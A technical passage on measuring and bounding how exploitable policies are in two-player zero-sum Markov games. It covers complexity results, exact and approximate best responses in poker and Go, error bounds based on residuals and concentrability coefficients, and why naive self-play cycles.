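The difficulty depends on whether the players move simultaneously or alternately, and on whether γ is fixed or part of the input. Whether γ is fixed matters because difficulty is standardly measured by how running time grows with the length of the input. Writing γ = 0.999999999 takes only nine digits, but value iteration needs about 25 billion rounds to guarantee an error of 0.01 at that γ. Value iteration runs in polynomial time for any fixed γ, but its running time is exponential in the number of digits when γ may vary.

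For a fixed γ, value iteration approximates V* in polynomial time whether moves are simultaneous or alternating. With alternating moves, policy iteration finds V* exactly, and Asadi and colleagues note that it is strongly polynomial. In *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration*, Loff and Skomra (2026) describe policy iteration's running time as polynomial in 1/(1−γ), so the bound grows as γ approaches 1.

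With simultaneous moves, V* may be irrational, and computing optimal policies exactly is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem. Hansen and Nie add that this computation is in FIXP, the class of problems that can be expressed as finding a fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic, maxima and minima, and that its precise complexity is still open.

When γ may vary, the difficulty is in finding near-optimal policies. A near-optimal pair with a short description always exists. As shown above, moving a probability of d in each state of an optimal policy worsens its value by at most d/(1−γ)², so it is enough to round probabilities to about ε(1−γ)², which takes few digits. Two best-response calculations can then check the pair in polynomial time. Approximating V* therefore belongs to TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions are easy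 to check. Hansen and Nie cite a proof that places it in a much smaller class, UEOPL, whose problems have a unique solution at the end of a single, possibly very long, path.

Asadi and Chatterjee extend TFNP membership to discount factors so close to 1 that writing out their digits would take exponential space. Rounding fails there because near-optimal policies may need probabilities too small to write in the usual way. These discount factors matter because they make the discounted value approximate the value of the game with long-run average payoffs.

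Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) report in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* that they had earlier found a method that needs only about k log(1/ε) applications of the operator for k states, however close γ is to 1. But choosing where to apply the operator next took exponential time. They then proved that a solver can split the states into two groups and combine the solutions. Feodorov and Haslebacher used this result to reduce the exponent of the running time from roughly k to roughly √k.

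Soleymani and Farina reduced it further, to roughly the square of log k. Their algorithm keeps a cube that always contains V*, with one dimension for each state. In every round it cuts an eighth off the cube in each dimension, from whichever side is safe. The hard part is finding the safe side. The algorithm does this by solving problems with half as many states to get weak indications, and combining many of them by majority vote. Each indication is reliable only when V* is very near a face. Shrinking the cube to a thousandth of its width takes 52 rounds, whatever γ is.

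The running time is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. This holds for approximating V* in games with simultaneous moves and, through known reductions, for solving games with alternating moves exactly. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a release of manuscripts written by an unreleased OpenAI model, also contains quasipolynomial algorithms for several games with alternating moves. One decides which positions have a value of at least 0 in alternating games with chance and long-run average payoffs. Lu and colleagues report that its running time for an input of length L is 2 to a power proportional to (log L)². Soleymani and Farina explain that the OpenAI algorithms rely on the fact that raising an estimate never lowers the operator's output, but their own method doesn't need this property.

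It is less clear whether polynomial time is enough when γ may vary. Lu and colleagues give a polynomial algorithm for two kinds of alternating games: those with long-run average payoffs and a fixed number of positions where chance decides the next move, and discounted games without chance. Their proof depends on a lemma, built on another OpenAI construction, that approximates a fixed point of any map that never increases distances. Applying the lemma to the Shapley operator would approximate V* in polynomial time for simultaneous moves and every γ, which Soleymani and Farina describe as a central open problem. The main theorem of Lu and colleagues is much narrower than that, and Asadi and Chatterjee, writing in the same month, still call it a major open question whether alternating games with chance have a polynomial algorithm. The lemma therefore needs an independent check before anyone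 relies on it.

| | γ fixed | γ part of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating moves, exact V* | polynomial | quasipolynomial |
| Simultaneous moves, V* to within ε | polynomial | quasipolynomial |
| Simultaneous moves, exact V* | may be irrational | may be irrational; as hard as the square-root sum problem |

These results do not change which algorithm a practitioner should run at ordinary discount factors. For 1,000 states, γ = 0.99 and an error of 1% of the payoff range, Soleymani and Farina's bound exceeds 10^45 operations even if its unspecified constant is 1, while value iteration needs 459 rounds of 1,000 small linear programs.

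Policy iteration also performs far better in practice than its worst cases suggest. Loff and Skomra, and independently Asadi and colleagues, explain this for alternating games without chance. They show that after a small random amount is added to each reward of even the hardest game, variants of policy iteration solve the resulting game in polynomial time, either with high probability or on average. Asadi and colleagues point out that this explanation does not extend to games with chance, because a known lower bound rules it out even for a single player.

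### When the best response is out of reach

All these methods visit every state, which is impossible in most games that people care about. Lagoudakis and Parr already noted that in large state spaces even the change r in the stopping rule is essentially impossible to compute. A tester can still search for a strong opponent, or train one by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of the policy. Suppose this produces an opponent y. Since V^{x,y} is at least L(x),

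gap of x ≥ V* − V^{x,y}.

If a strong opponent holds a policy well below V*, the policy's gap must be large, but a high score against a weak opponent doesn't prove that the gap is small. For example, the 0.6 seeker scores at least V* against a fair-coin hider and against one who always picks room 1. It scores below V* only against a hider who favours room 2.

In larger games the right opponent may be much harder to find. Suppose a program plays perfectly unless its opponent makes one particular sequence of 20 choices, each between two moves, after which the program always loses. An opponent that explores at random finds the sequence about once in a million games and gets no reward for completing part of it. A training run of 100,000 games would probably miss the sequence, even though the gap is as large as it can be.

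The lower bound also has statistical error when the payoff is estimated from a sample of games. With 400 games that each end in a win or a loss, the margin of error is up to about five percentage points either way. If the tester picks the most successful of many opponents, that opponent's results in the games used to pick it will be biased upward, so the final measurement needs new games.

An upper bound on the gap requires a lower bound on L(x), which playing x against a single opponent cannot provide. One way to get it is to compute the opponent's best response to x in a simpler game that gives the opponent extra information or extra moves. The opponent does at least as well in that game, so the payoff of x there is at most L(x). The bound may be useless if the opponent gains too much, as when the hider can see the seeker's choice before moving and every seeker gets 0.

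### Measurements in poker and Go

The best-known measurements come from poker and Go, neither of which is a discounted Markov game with full information and simultaneous moves. In poker each player has hidden cards, so the players don't share a known state, and there is no local matrix game to solve at each point. In Go the players see everything and move alternately. Both games end without discounting, so the stopping rule for value iteration does not apply. The worst case is still defined the same way, and V* still lies between L(x) and U(y).

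In these games, if each player takes each seat half the time, neither has an advantage. V* is therefore zero when one player's winnings are the other's losses, and one half when a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Since V* is known, computing a best response to the policy is enough to find its gap.

#### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

In two-player limit Texas hold'em, bet sizes are fixed and there are about 3 × 10^14 decision points. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues computed exact best responses in this game in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011). Their method follows the public events (bets and shared cards) and at each point evaluates every possible private hand together. This avoids much repeated work and lets many processors share the job. One calculation took 76 days of processor time.

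The least exploitable program measured from the 2010 computer poker competition lost about 135 thousandths of a big blind per game to its best response. A player who folds every hand loses 750, so the program was much closer to perfect play than to always folding, but an expert opponent would consider 135 a very large profit. Programmers of the time solved a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical. As the solution of the simplified game improved, its loss in the real game fell at first and then rose again, because the policy had adapted to opponents who were subject to the same simplification. A small gap in a model of a game therefore does not guarantee a small gap in the game itself.

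In *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues ran their program for 68 days on 4,800 processors. The resulting policy lost only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game to an exact best response, averaged over the two seats. The best responses also put the game's value to the dealer between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game. These bounds are a two-sided certificate of the kind described above, in a game with hidden information.

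#### Searching for replies in no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em, where players may choose their bet sizes, is far too large for the full calculation. *DeepStack* reports tests with local best response, which looks only a short way ahead and assumes that nobody bets again afterwards. Because this is not a true best response, its winnings are a lower bound on what the tested program could lose. Local best response won more than three big blinds per game against the competition programs Slumbot and Act1, over four times what a player would lose by folding every hand.

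One policy in these tests was computed for a version of the game with only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost to it by 424 thousandths of a big blind per game when limited to calling or folding, but won by 2,403 when given a wide choice of bets on the later rounds. The policy therefore did worse than folding every hand, yet a tester who tried only the restricted version would have found no weakness. DeepStack beat all four versions of local best response, which is encouraging but sets no upper limit on its gap.

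#### Trained opponents in Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They froze KataGo and trained an opponent only to beat it. The opponent used KataGo's network in its search to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, and then captured the ring, which KataGo had wrongly treated as safe. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but it lost to human amateurs.

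If a win counts as 1 and each player plays each colour in half the games, V* is 0.5 and KataGo's worst-case value is below 0.03. Its gap is therefore more than 0.47, out of a possible 0.5. This bound depends only on the opponent's results against KataGo, so the opponent's weakness against amateurs doesn't affect it.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* then tested repaired programs. One had trained on hand-made examples of the ring attack, another against a series of newly trained attackers, and a third used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences worked well against the original attack, so a test that reused the old opponent would have suggested that the gap was nearly closed. But newly trained opponents won between about 78% and 91% of games. Each repaired program therefore needs a new search for opponents that can beat it, and a failed search can show only that this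 kind of search, with this much computing power, found none.

#### Work from 2025 and 2026

Exact measurement has since become practical for more games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph and colleagues released fast best-response calculations for several fairly large games with hidden information, including a form of noughts and crosses in which players don't see each other's marks. They used them to compare the exact worst-case performance of training methods over thousands of runs. Earlier comparisons at this scale often had to rely on matches or on trained opponents, whose strength varies between runs.

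Results for the largest games are still mostly match results. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that the program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion of Stratego, by 15 games to one with four draws. Stratego players can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces, and Ataraxos learned the game by playing 163 million games against itself. Counting draws as half, it scored 0.85 per game against Niemeijer. This is above the 0.5 that an optimal policy guarantees, so it gives no information about the gap.

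## From small errors at each state to a bound on the gap

A designer can compute the worst case of a finished policy directly in a small game, but in a large one can often control only the errors at individual states, both in how the policy plays each local game and in the estimates of future payoff. Both kinds of error can lead to a much larger gap, because a best response can make a player repeat the same mistake every round. With a discount factor γ, a mistake repeated every round reduces the player's payoff by 1/(1−γ) times as much as one made once.

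### Mistakes in the local games

For a fixed policy x, let T_x be the operator that lets only the min player optimise:

(T_x V)(s) = min over b of Σ x(a|s) Q_V(s,a,b).

The fixed point of this operator is the worst-case value L(x). Like the Shapley operator T, it shrinks distances by a factor of γ, and raising an estimate never lowers its output. In *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019) call the version for alternating moves a "half" Bellman operator.

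The local loss of x at s is V*(s) − (T_x V*)(s). This is what x can lose if the max player uses it for one round and both players then play optimally. Suppose the local loss is at most δ at every state, and let g be the largest gap at any state. Since L(x) = T_x L(x),

V* − L(x) = (V* − T_x V*) + (T_x V* − T_x L(x)) ≤ δ + γg.

The first bracket is the loss in the current round, and the second is the discounted loss from later rounds. The inequality holds at every state, including the one where the gap is g, so g ≤ δ + γg and therefore

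gap of x ≤ δ/(1−γ).

In the two-room game, the local game built from V* pays 1 for a match and 0.818 for a miss. If the seeker chooses room 2 with probability 0.4 and the hider picks room 2, the seeker's expected payoff in the local game is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.818 = 0.891, so the local loss is 0.018. The bound on the gap is 0.18, but the actual gap is 0.040. A seeker who never chooses room 2 has a local loss of 1/11 and a gap of 10/11, which equals the bound of 10 times the local loss.

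The two seekers differ in how often they repeat their mistake. Against a hider in room 2, the first seeker misses with probability 0.6, so the gap g satisfies g = 0.018 + 0.9 × 0.6 × g. The gap is therefore 1/0.46, or about 2.2, times the local loss of 0.018. The other seeker always misses, so 0.6 becomes 1 and the gap is 10 times its local loss. The bound is tight whenever a best response can keep the game forever in states where the policy loses the full δ.

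A more detailed version of the bound follows the states that play actually visits. If the min player uses a best response to x and s_t is the state in round t, then

gap of x ≤ E( loss(s₀) + γ loss(s₁) + γ² loss(s₂) + … ).

An error in a state that a best response never reaches does not add to the gap. Perolat and colleagues note that errors also stay bounded without discounting if, whatever the players do, the game has at least a fixed positive probability of ending within some fixed number of rounds.

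### Mistakes in the estimate of the value

Designers seldom know V*, so they build the local games from an estimate v. Suppose v is within ε of V* at every state and x solves the resulting local games exactly, which means that T_x v = Tv. Then

V* = TV* ≤ Tv + γε = T_x v + γε ≤ T_x V* + 2γε.

The error counts twice because v may be too low where a good action leads and too high where a bad one leads. The local loss of x is at most 2γε, so the previous bound gives

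gap of x ≤ 2γε/(1−γ).

A game with one decision shows that no smaller factor works in general. In the starting state, the max player can stay, which pays −2γε, or leave for an absorbing state that pays 0 forever. Leaving is optimal, so both states are worth 0. Now let the estimate be +ε for the starting state and −ε for the absorbing one. Staying appears to be worth −2γε + γε = −γε, and leaving appears to be worth 0 − γε, which is the same. A policy that always stays therefore solves the local game, but it pays 2γε in every round and loses 2γε/(1−γ) in total. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.18. (Making it very slightly cheaper to stay would break the tie in favour of staying, and adding 2γε to every reward would remove the negative numbers without changing the gap.)

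The opponent has no influence in this example, so the factor of 18 arises even in an ordinary Markov decision process. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 198.

The gap is often much smaller than the bound, because an error in v matters only if it changes the solution of a local game. In the two-room game, the estimate after one round of value iteration is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.409. The bound allows a gap of 7.4 for an error of that size, but the estimate already yields the optimal policy, a fair coin flip.

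The bound does not need the factor 1/(1−γ) when the estimate v satisfies v ≤ Tv at every state. If x solves the local games built from v, then T_x v = Tv ≥ v, so applying T_x repeatedly never lowers the result. The results converge to L(x), so L(x) ≥ Tv and the gap is at most V* − Tv ≤ γε. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.009 instead of 0.18. When rewards are not negative, value iteration from 0 always produces estimates that satisfy the condition. The condition fails in the stay-or-leave game, where applying T lowers the estimate at the starting state from 0.01 to −0.009. Sidford and colleagues design their algorithm for games with alternating moves so that its estimates and strategies keep similar monotonicity properties.

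### Starting from the residual

Lagoudakis and Parr replace the unknown error ε with the residual, r = ‖Tv − v‖, which depends only on the estimate v and the rules of the game. The stopping rule for value iteration uses the same quantity.

Their argument compares two operators. T has the fixed point V*, T_x has the fixed point L(x), and both turn v into the same new estimate Tv, because x solves the local games built from v. The stopping rule applies to each of them, so V* and L(x) both lie within γr/(1−γ) of Tv. Hence

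gap of x ≤ 2γr/(1−γ).

Lagoudakis and Parr state the bound as 2r/(1−γ) and remark that it can be tightened by a factor of γ. They generalise a bound by Williams and Baird for Markov decision processes. Since that bound is tight, the one for Markov games must be too.

A small example attains the bound. A player chooses once between two absorbing states, with γ = 0.9. The good state pays 0.02 in every round, so it is worth 0.2, and the bad state pays nothing. The estimate is 0.1 for both and 0.09 for the starting state. Applying T raises the good state's estimate to 0.11, lowers the bad state's to 0.09 and leaves the starting state's unchanged, so the residual is 0.01. The two options look equally good under the estimate, and a player who picks the bad one loses 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

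| | Stay or leave | One choice between two absorbing states |
|---|---|---|
| Largest local loss δ | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Largest error ε of the estimate | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Residual r | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| Bound from δ | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Bound from ε | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Bound from r | 0.342 | 0.18 |
| Actual gap | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Neither the error nor the residual is always the better starting point. The residual can be nearly twice the error, as in the stay-or-leave game, or only 1−γ times the error, as in the other example. If the residual is known, it is better to use it directly. Converting it into an error first, with ε ≤ r/(1−γ), and then applying the bound for ε gives 2γr/(1−γ)², which is ten times the direct bound at γ = 0.9.

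Lagoudakis and Parr call their results "more motivational than practical". Even in a large game, though, the residual can serve as an objective to minimise. In *Softened Approximate Policy Iteration for Markov Games*, Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016) apply variants of Newton's method to it and show that several existing algorithms are special cases of this approach.

### Combining both kinds of error

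In practice the estimate is inconsistent and the policy also solves the local games only roughly. Suppose v has residual r, and x falls short of the value by at most δ in each local game built from v. V* is still at most Tv + γr/(1−γ). On the other side, T_x v is at least Tv − δ and differs from v by at most r + δ. The stopping rule for T_x then puts L(x) no lower than Tv − (δ + γr)/(1−γ). Subtracting gives

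gap of x ≤ (δ + 2γr)/(1−γ).

When r = 0, the estimate equals V* and this bound reduces to the one for local losses. When δ = 0, it reduces to the bound of Lagoudakis and Parr.

Zhang proves a similar inequality for a pair of policies in 2026 and uses it to design a learning algorithm:

duality gap ≤ 2/(1−γ)² × (largest local duality gap + residual).

This bound has a factor of 2/(1−γ)² instead of the 2/(1−γ) in the other bounds (200 instead of 20 at γ = 0.9) only because its two sides use different units. Zhang's estimate w approximates (1−γ)V*, and the local games use rewards multiplied by 1−γ, so the local duality gap and the residual on the right are both smaller by that factor. The duality gap on the left is in ordinary units. Converting the right side to ordinary units cancels one factor of 1−γ and leaves 2/(1−γ).

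For example, suppose γ = 0.9, the largest local duality gap is 0.02 and the residual is 0.01, both in ordinary units. In Zhang's units they are 0.002 and 0.001, so the bound on the two players' combined gap is 200 × 0.003 = 0.6. The same calculation in ordinary units is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6. Since x's local loss cannot exceed the local duality gap, the one-sided inequality bounds x's gap alone by (0.02 + 0.018)/0.1 = 0.38.

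The factor of 2 in Zhang's proof comes from bounding each player's policy separately. Against any opponent, y concedes at most the estimate plus (local duality gap + residual)/(1−γ), and x earns at least the estimate minus the same amount, so the gap between their worst cases is at most twice that amount.

### Errors that enter at every iteration

A real square appears when an algorithm makes new errors each time it updates its estimate. Perolat and colleagues analyse a family of algorithms that alternate between two steps. The greedy step picks a policy x that comes within ε' of solving every local game built from the current estimate. The evaluation step applies T_x to the estimate m times, with an error of up to ε in the result. With m = 1 this is value iteration, and as m grows it approaches policy iteration. After many iterations the gap is at most

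(2γε + ε')/(1−γ)².

The case m = 1 shows where the formula comes from. Each update shrinks the old error by a factor of γ and adds new error, so the estimate can be too low by as much as (ε + ε')/(1−γ) or too high by as much as ε/(1−γ). A policy chosen from such an estimate has a local loss of at most γ(2ε + ε')/(1−γ) + ε', which simplifies to (2γε + ε')/(1−γ). This loss can recur in every round of play, which contributes the other factor of 1/(1−γ).

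At γ = 0.9, an evaluation error of 0.01 in each iteration allows a gap of 1.8, out of a possible 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is useless because it allows a gap of 198, when no gap can exceed 100. Pérolat and colleagues call this sensitivity to γ the main weakness of their result. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies* (Pérolat, Piot and colleagues, 2016) obtains better bounds by letting the strategy change from round to round.

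### Why large games need averages

All these bounds depend on the error at the worst state. A table with a separate entry for each state can make that error small, but large games have too many states for a table. Programs for these games instead use function approximation, which is a neural network or another formula with far fewer parameters than there are states. Training fits the parameters to examples and makes the average error over those examples small, but it may leave a large error at a few states. If an estimate is wrong by 1 at one state in a million and exact elsewhere, its average error is a millionth, but ε is still 1.

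Perolat and colleagues therefore measure errors by weighted averages, for which supervised learning theory provides guarantees. Training keeps the average error small under one distribution over states, σ, but they measure the gap from starting states drawn from a second distribution, ρ. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction.

The average error under σ is informative only if play doesn't concentrate on states that σ neglects. Let d(s) be the discounted share of rounds that play spends in state s when the game starts from ρ and the min player uses a best response to x:

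d(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s).

The detailed version of the first bound then becomes

gap of x ≤ Σ d(s) loss(s) / (1−γ) ≤ C/(1−γ) × (average loss under σ),

where C is the largest ratio d(s)/σ(s) at any state.

The house with a cellar shows how much C can matter. Take again the seeker who tosses a fair coin upstairs but always searches the same room in the cellar, and suppose that 99% of training takes place upstairs and 1% in the cellar. The local loss is 0 upstairs and 1/11 in the cellar, or 0.0009 on average. (Nobody can lose anything in the state "over", so we can leave it out.)

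- If there is no staircase and games start on each floor as often as in training, C is 1. The bound is 0.0009/0.1 = 0.009, which is the actual gap.
- If every game starts upstairs and the hider can take the stairs, the hider goes down at once. Play then spends a share of 0.9 in the cellar, so C is 0.9/0.01 = 90. The bound is 0.818, which is again the actual gap.

The seeker and its average loss are the same in both cases, but the gap is 90 times larger with the staircase.

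### Concentrability coefficients

Before training, nobody knows which policy will result or what its best response will be. The usual remedy is to take the largest ratio over all possible behaviour. For each number of rounds j, let c(j) be the largest value of

(probability of being in s after j rounds, starting from ρ) / σ(s)

over all states s and all sequences of j policy pairs. A weighted average of these numbers over j is called a concentrability coefficient. It measures how strongly the players, acting together if necessary, can concentrate play on states that are rare in training. If they can reach a state that σ never visits, the coefficient is infinite, which is why Zhao and colleagues require σ to give every state a positive probability.

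In the simplest case of their theorem, Perolat and colleagues take plain averages of the errors under σ and of the gap under ρ. Ignoring a term that vanishes as the number of iterations grows, the average gap is at most

(2γC₁ε + C₀ε')/(1−γ)²,

where ε and ε' are now the largest average errors in any iteration, and C₁ and C₀ are two slightly different weighted averages of c(j). The weights in C₁ are proportional to jγ^j. At γ = 0.9 their mean is 19 rounds ahead, so what matters is where the players can steer the game over a fairly long stretch of play.

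The full theorem also covers averages of p-th powers, like those in the paper's family of measures for the gap. The bound then depends on the p-th root of the coefficient, so a coefficient of a million becomes a factor of 1,000 when p = 2. But the training error must be small under a measure that gives more weight to large errors. As p grows, the root approaches 1 and the result approaches the worst-state bound.

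Perolat and colleagues also tested a version that learns from sampled moves. In Alesia, two players with a budget of 20 each make secret bids, and the higher bid moves a token one box towards that player's end of a five-box board. The program fitted regression trees to between 2,500 and 10,000 random moves, with m from 1 to 5. Each of the m fits in an iteration adds an error, so at γ = 0.9 and with the same coefficient, their bound is about four times larger for m = 5 than for m = 1. In the experiment, larger values of m reduced the error faster at first, but smaller values gave a lower final error, as the bound suggests. However, the reported error is the squared distance between the learned and true values, so it does not show how large the gaps of the resulting policies were.

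Other papers use variants of the coefficient. Programs that estimate a payoff for each combination of state and actions need training data that also covers the actions, so *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) defines the ratio over states and both players' actions together. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) needs only a weaker condition for learning from a fixed dataset, based on the "clipped unilateral" coefficient.

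### When the coefficient is as large as the number of states

If σ is uniform over S states, each state has probability 1/S, and since no probability exceeds 1, the ratio is at most S. This also limits the coefficient in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022), which uses one distribution for both training and evaluation.

Multiplying the average error by S removes the advantage of averaging, because the result is the sum of the errors at all states, which is at least as large as the worst single error. With a million states and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 from the local errors would require an average error of at most 10⁻⁸.

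This extreme is common in board games. In a game without chance that begins in a fixed position, a given sequence of moves always leads to the same position. The ratio is then S for every j, and the coefficient is also S. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, so bounds of this kind give no useful guarantee for a Go program trained on uniformly drawn positions. The attack on KataGo shows that this danger exists in practice, since it steered play into positions that the program misjudged.

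Randomness in the transitions can keep c(j) small. If no choice of actions can make any next state more likely than K/S, then c(j) is at most K for every j ≥ 1. For example, K is 2 if the players can make a state at most twice as likely as under a uniform draw. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe a small coefficient as a restriction on the game's dynamics. They prefer it to the assumption of Daskalakis and colleagues that every round ends the game with at least a certain probability, which they consider hard to check in practice. Neither condition implies the other, and the coefficient is also hard to check because it involves a maximum over all sequences of policies.

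Zhao and colleagues cite a single-player learning example by Agarwal and colleagues showing that some dependence on this coefficient is unavoidable. The choice of training distribution σ still matters, because one that favours the states a strong opponent would seek out can have a far smaller ratio than a uniform one. For a finished policy, only the ratio produced by the opponent's best response to it matters.

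### Games with a fixed number of rounds

If a game lasts exactly H rounds, without discounting, and the policy may differ from round to round, local losses simply add up. *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* proves this by working backwards from the end. Let δ_h be the largest local loss in round h, measured with the true values of what follows. After the last round there is nothing left to lose. In any earlier round, the policy loses at most δ_h immediately, plus whatever it can lose from the next round on. Hence

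gap of x ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_H.

If every loss is at most δ, the gap is at most Hδ, where H replaces the factor 1/(1−γ) from the discounted case. The sum of the losses gives a tighter bound when they differ, because a mistake the policy makes only in round 3 counts once. In a discounted game, by contrast, a stationary policy repeats its mistake whenever play returns to the same state.

The loss from errors in the estimates still grows quadratically with the number of rounds. Suppose a designer computes the estimates backwards from the last round, adding an error of up to ε at each step. With k rounds left, the estimate may be wrong by up to kε, which causes a local loss of up to 2kε in the round before. Over a game of H rounds, these losses can total H(H−1)ε. For H = 10 and ε = 0.01 that is 0.9, half the discounted bound of 1.8 at γ = 0.9.

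Splitting the error by round also helps show where a method fails. *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* does this for a two-round game whose first-round rewards are about a tenth of those in the second. One tested method, independent natural policy gradient, fully updates its estimates at every step. Its local duality gap shrank steadily in the second round but kept oscillating around a level above zero in the first. The first-round gap is a lower bound on the duality gap of the whole game, so good play in the second round could not make up for it.

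## Training a policy to make the gap small

The bounds above relate the gap to errors in a policy and its estimates, so a training method should make those errors small. The natural candidate is self-play, in which two learners play each other and each improves against the other's current policy. The simplest forms of self-play can run forever without reducing either policy's gap. Successful methods either let one player learn much faster than the other or damp the cycles that arise when both learn at the same speed.

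### Why simple self-play fails

Suppose both players repeatedly make a small change to their policies in the direction that most improves their own payoff. This is gradient descent-ascent. In the two-room game, let a = q − 1/2 and b = h − 1/2 be the seeker's and the hider's biases towards room 1. The chance of a match is m = 1/2 + 2ab, so the payoff has slope gb in the seeker's probability q and slope ga in the hider's probability h, where g = 0.2/(0.1 + 0.9m)². With a learning rate η, the biases become

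a + ηgb and b − ηga,

so the squared distance from the equilibrium, a² + b², grows by a factor of 1 + η²g².

The seeker shifts towards the room the hider favours, the hider shifts away from the room the seeker favours, and their policies spiral outwards from the equilibrium. At η = 0.15, their squared distance from the equilibrium grows by about 1% per round when they are near it. Eventually the players swing all the way from one room to the other, and the seeker's gap keeps returning to about 0.909.

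In a matrix game, the players can still get good policies by averaging everything they have played, because payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities. Daskalakis and colleagues warn that averaging may fail in a Markov game, where payoffs need not be linear.

Larger steps don't help. If each player in turn switches to a best response, the hider leaves the room that the seeker searches, the seeker follows, and the cycle never ends. Daskalakis and colleagues recount a 1990 result by Anne Condon, who showed that such cycles also occur in games where only one player moves in each state, so the need to randomise doesn't fully explain them. Condon also found that the policies do converge if one player improves its policy step by step while the other computes a full best response each time.

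Naive policy iteration, which Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed in 1969, can cycle even when the planner knows all the rules. It solves the local games for the current estimate, adopts both players' solutions, and uses the payoff of that pair as the next estimate. It never settles in the following game, which has one state and γ = 0.9.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | pays 0.2, play continues | pays 0, play continues |
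| Row 2 | pays 0.2, play continues | pays 1, game ends |

The value is 1, because row 2 guarantees at least 1 and column 2 concedes at most 1. Suppose the estimate starts at 0. Continuing appears to be worth nothing, so the min player prefers column 1, where it loses only 0.2. Losing 0.2 in every round comes to 2 in total, which becomes the next estimate. Continuing now appears to be worth 1.8, so the max player chooses row 1 to keep the game going, and the min player chooses column 2 to avoid losing the 0.2. The max player earns nothing from these choices, so the estimate returns to 0.

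In a Markov decision process, each new policy is at least as good as the last because the improvement step only maximises. Winnicki and Srikant explain that in a game the step maximises for one player and minimises for the other, so the payoff of the new pair can rise or fall. The method that Lagoudakis and Parr describe avoids this by evaluating x against its best response instead of the other policy in the pair, but each iteration takes a lot of computation.

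Winnicki and Srikant propose a cheaper repair: apply the Shapley operator T several times before choosing the policies. In the example, six applications turn an estimate of 0 into 0.937 and an estimate of 2 into 1.063. From either one, the players choose row 2 and column 2, which is optimal. Winnicki and Srikant prove that the method converges in every discounted game if the number n of extra applications is large enough. When the planner computes each pair's payoff exactly, their condition is

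γ^n (1 + 2/(1−γ)) < 1,

which requires n = 29 at γ = 0.9 and n = 528 at γ = 0.99.

The theorem doesn't show that the repaired method is faster than value iteration. At γ = 0.9, 29 applications of T alone reduce the error to less than 5% of its original size, but with the evaluation step included, the theorem guarantees only a reduction to 94%. The argument for speed is empirical. Winnicki and Srikant cite a 1978 study by Van der Wal, which found that naive policy iteration was faster in practice than value iteration but also gave an example where naive policy iteration fails to converge.

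### One slow learner and one fast learner

Daskalakis and colleagues turn Condon's convergent combination into a method for players who don't know the rules and don't see each other's actions. Instead of computing best responses, one player simply learns much faster. They repeat three steps:

1. Both players play one episode with their current policies, occasionally choosing an action uniformly at random to keep exploring.
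2. Each player estimates the slope of its payoff from that episode alone. The estimate is the total reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the player's own actions, which on average equals the true slope.
3. Each player moves its policy in the direction that helps it, then replaces the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities.

For a target gap of ε, the slow player's learning rate is proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε^6. At ε = 0.1, the fast player's learning rate is about 30,000 times larger, ignoring constants that depend on the game.

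The two-room game shows why this helps. Suppose both players know the exact slopes, and the seeker learns at rate η₁ and the hider at rate η₂. With small steps, a²/η₁ + b²/η₂ stays nearly constant, so the pair moves around an ellipse instead of a circle. The hider's bias cannot exceed 1/2, so after an initial phase the seeker's bias stays below roughly ½√(η₁/η₂). If the hider learns 10,000 times faster, q stays within about 0.005 of 1/2 and the seeker's gap stays below 0.002. The hider keeps swinging between the rooms, and its gap reaches 0.091 whenever it settles in one of them.

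The fast player is always close to a best response, so the slow player is in effect training to increase its own worst-case value L(x). The guarantee covers only the slow player because the fast player's policy may be a good response to the current x but easy for another opponent to exploit.

### Gradient dominance

Climbing a slope could still lead to a local peak far below the best policy, since the payoff isn't concave in x. Daskalakis and colleagues rule this out with a property called gradient dominance. Fix the min player's policy y. Let A(s,a) be how much the max player gains by taking action a once in state s and then returning to x. Let d and d' be the discounted shares of rounds that play spends in each state under x and under a best response x'. Then

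gain from switching to x' = Σ d'(s) Σ x'(a|s) A(s,a) / (1−γ),

largest gain along the slope = Σ d(s) max over a of A(s,a) / (1−γ).

The second line is what the max player would gain by moving to the most favourable policy if the payoff kept the slope it has at x. The two expressions differ mainly in how they weight the states. Since d(s) is at least (1−γ)ρ(s), counting only the first round,

gain from switching to x' ≤ (largest d'(s)/ρ(s)) / (1−γ) × largest gain along the slope.

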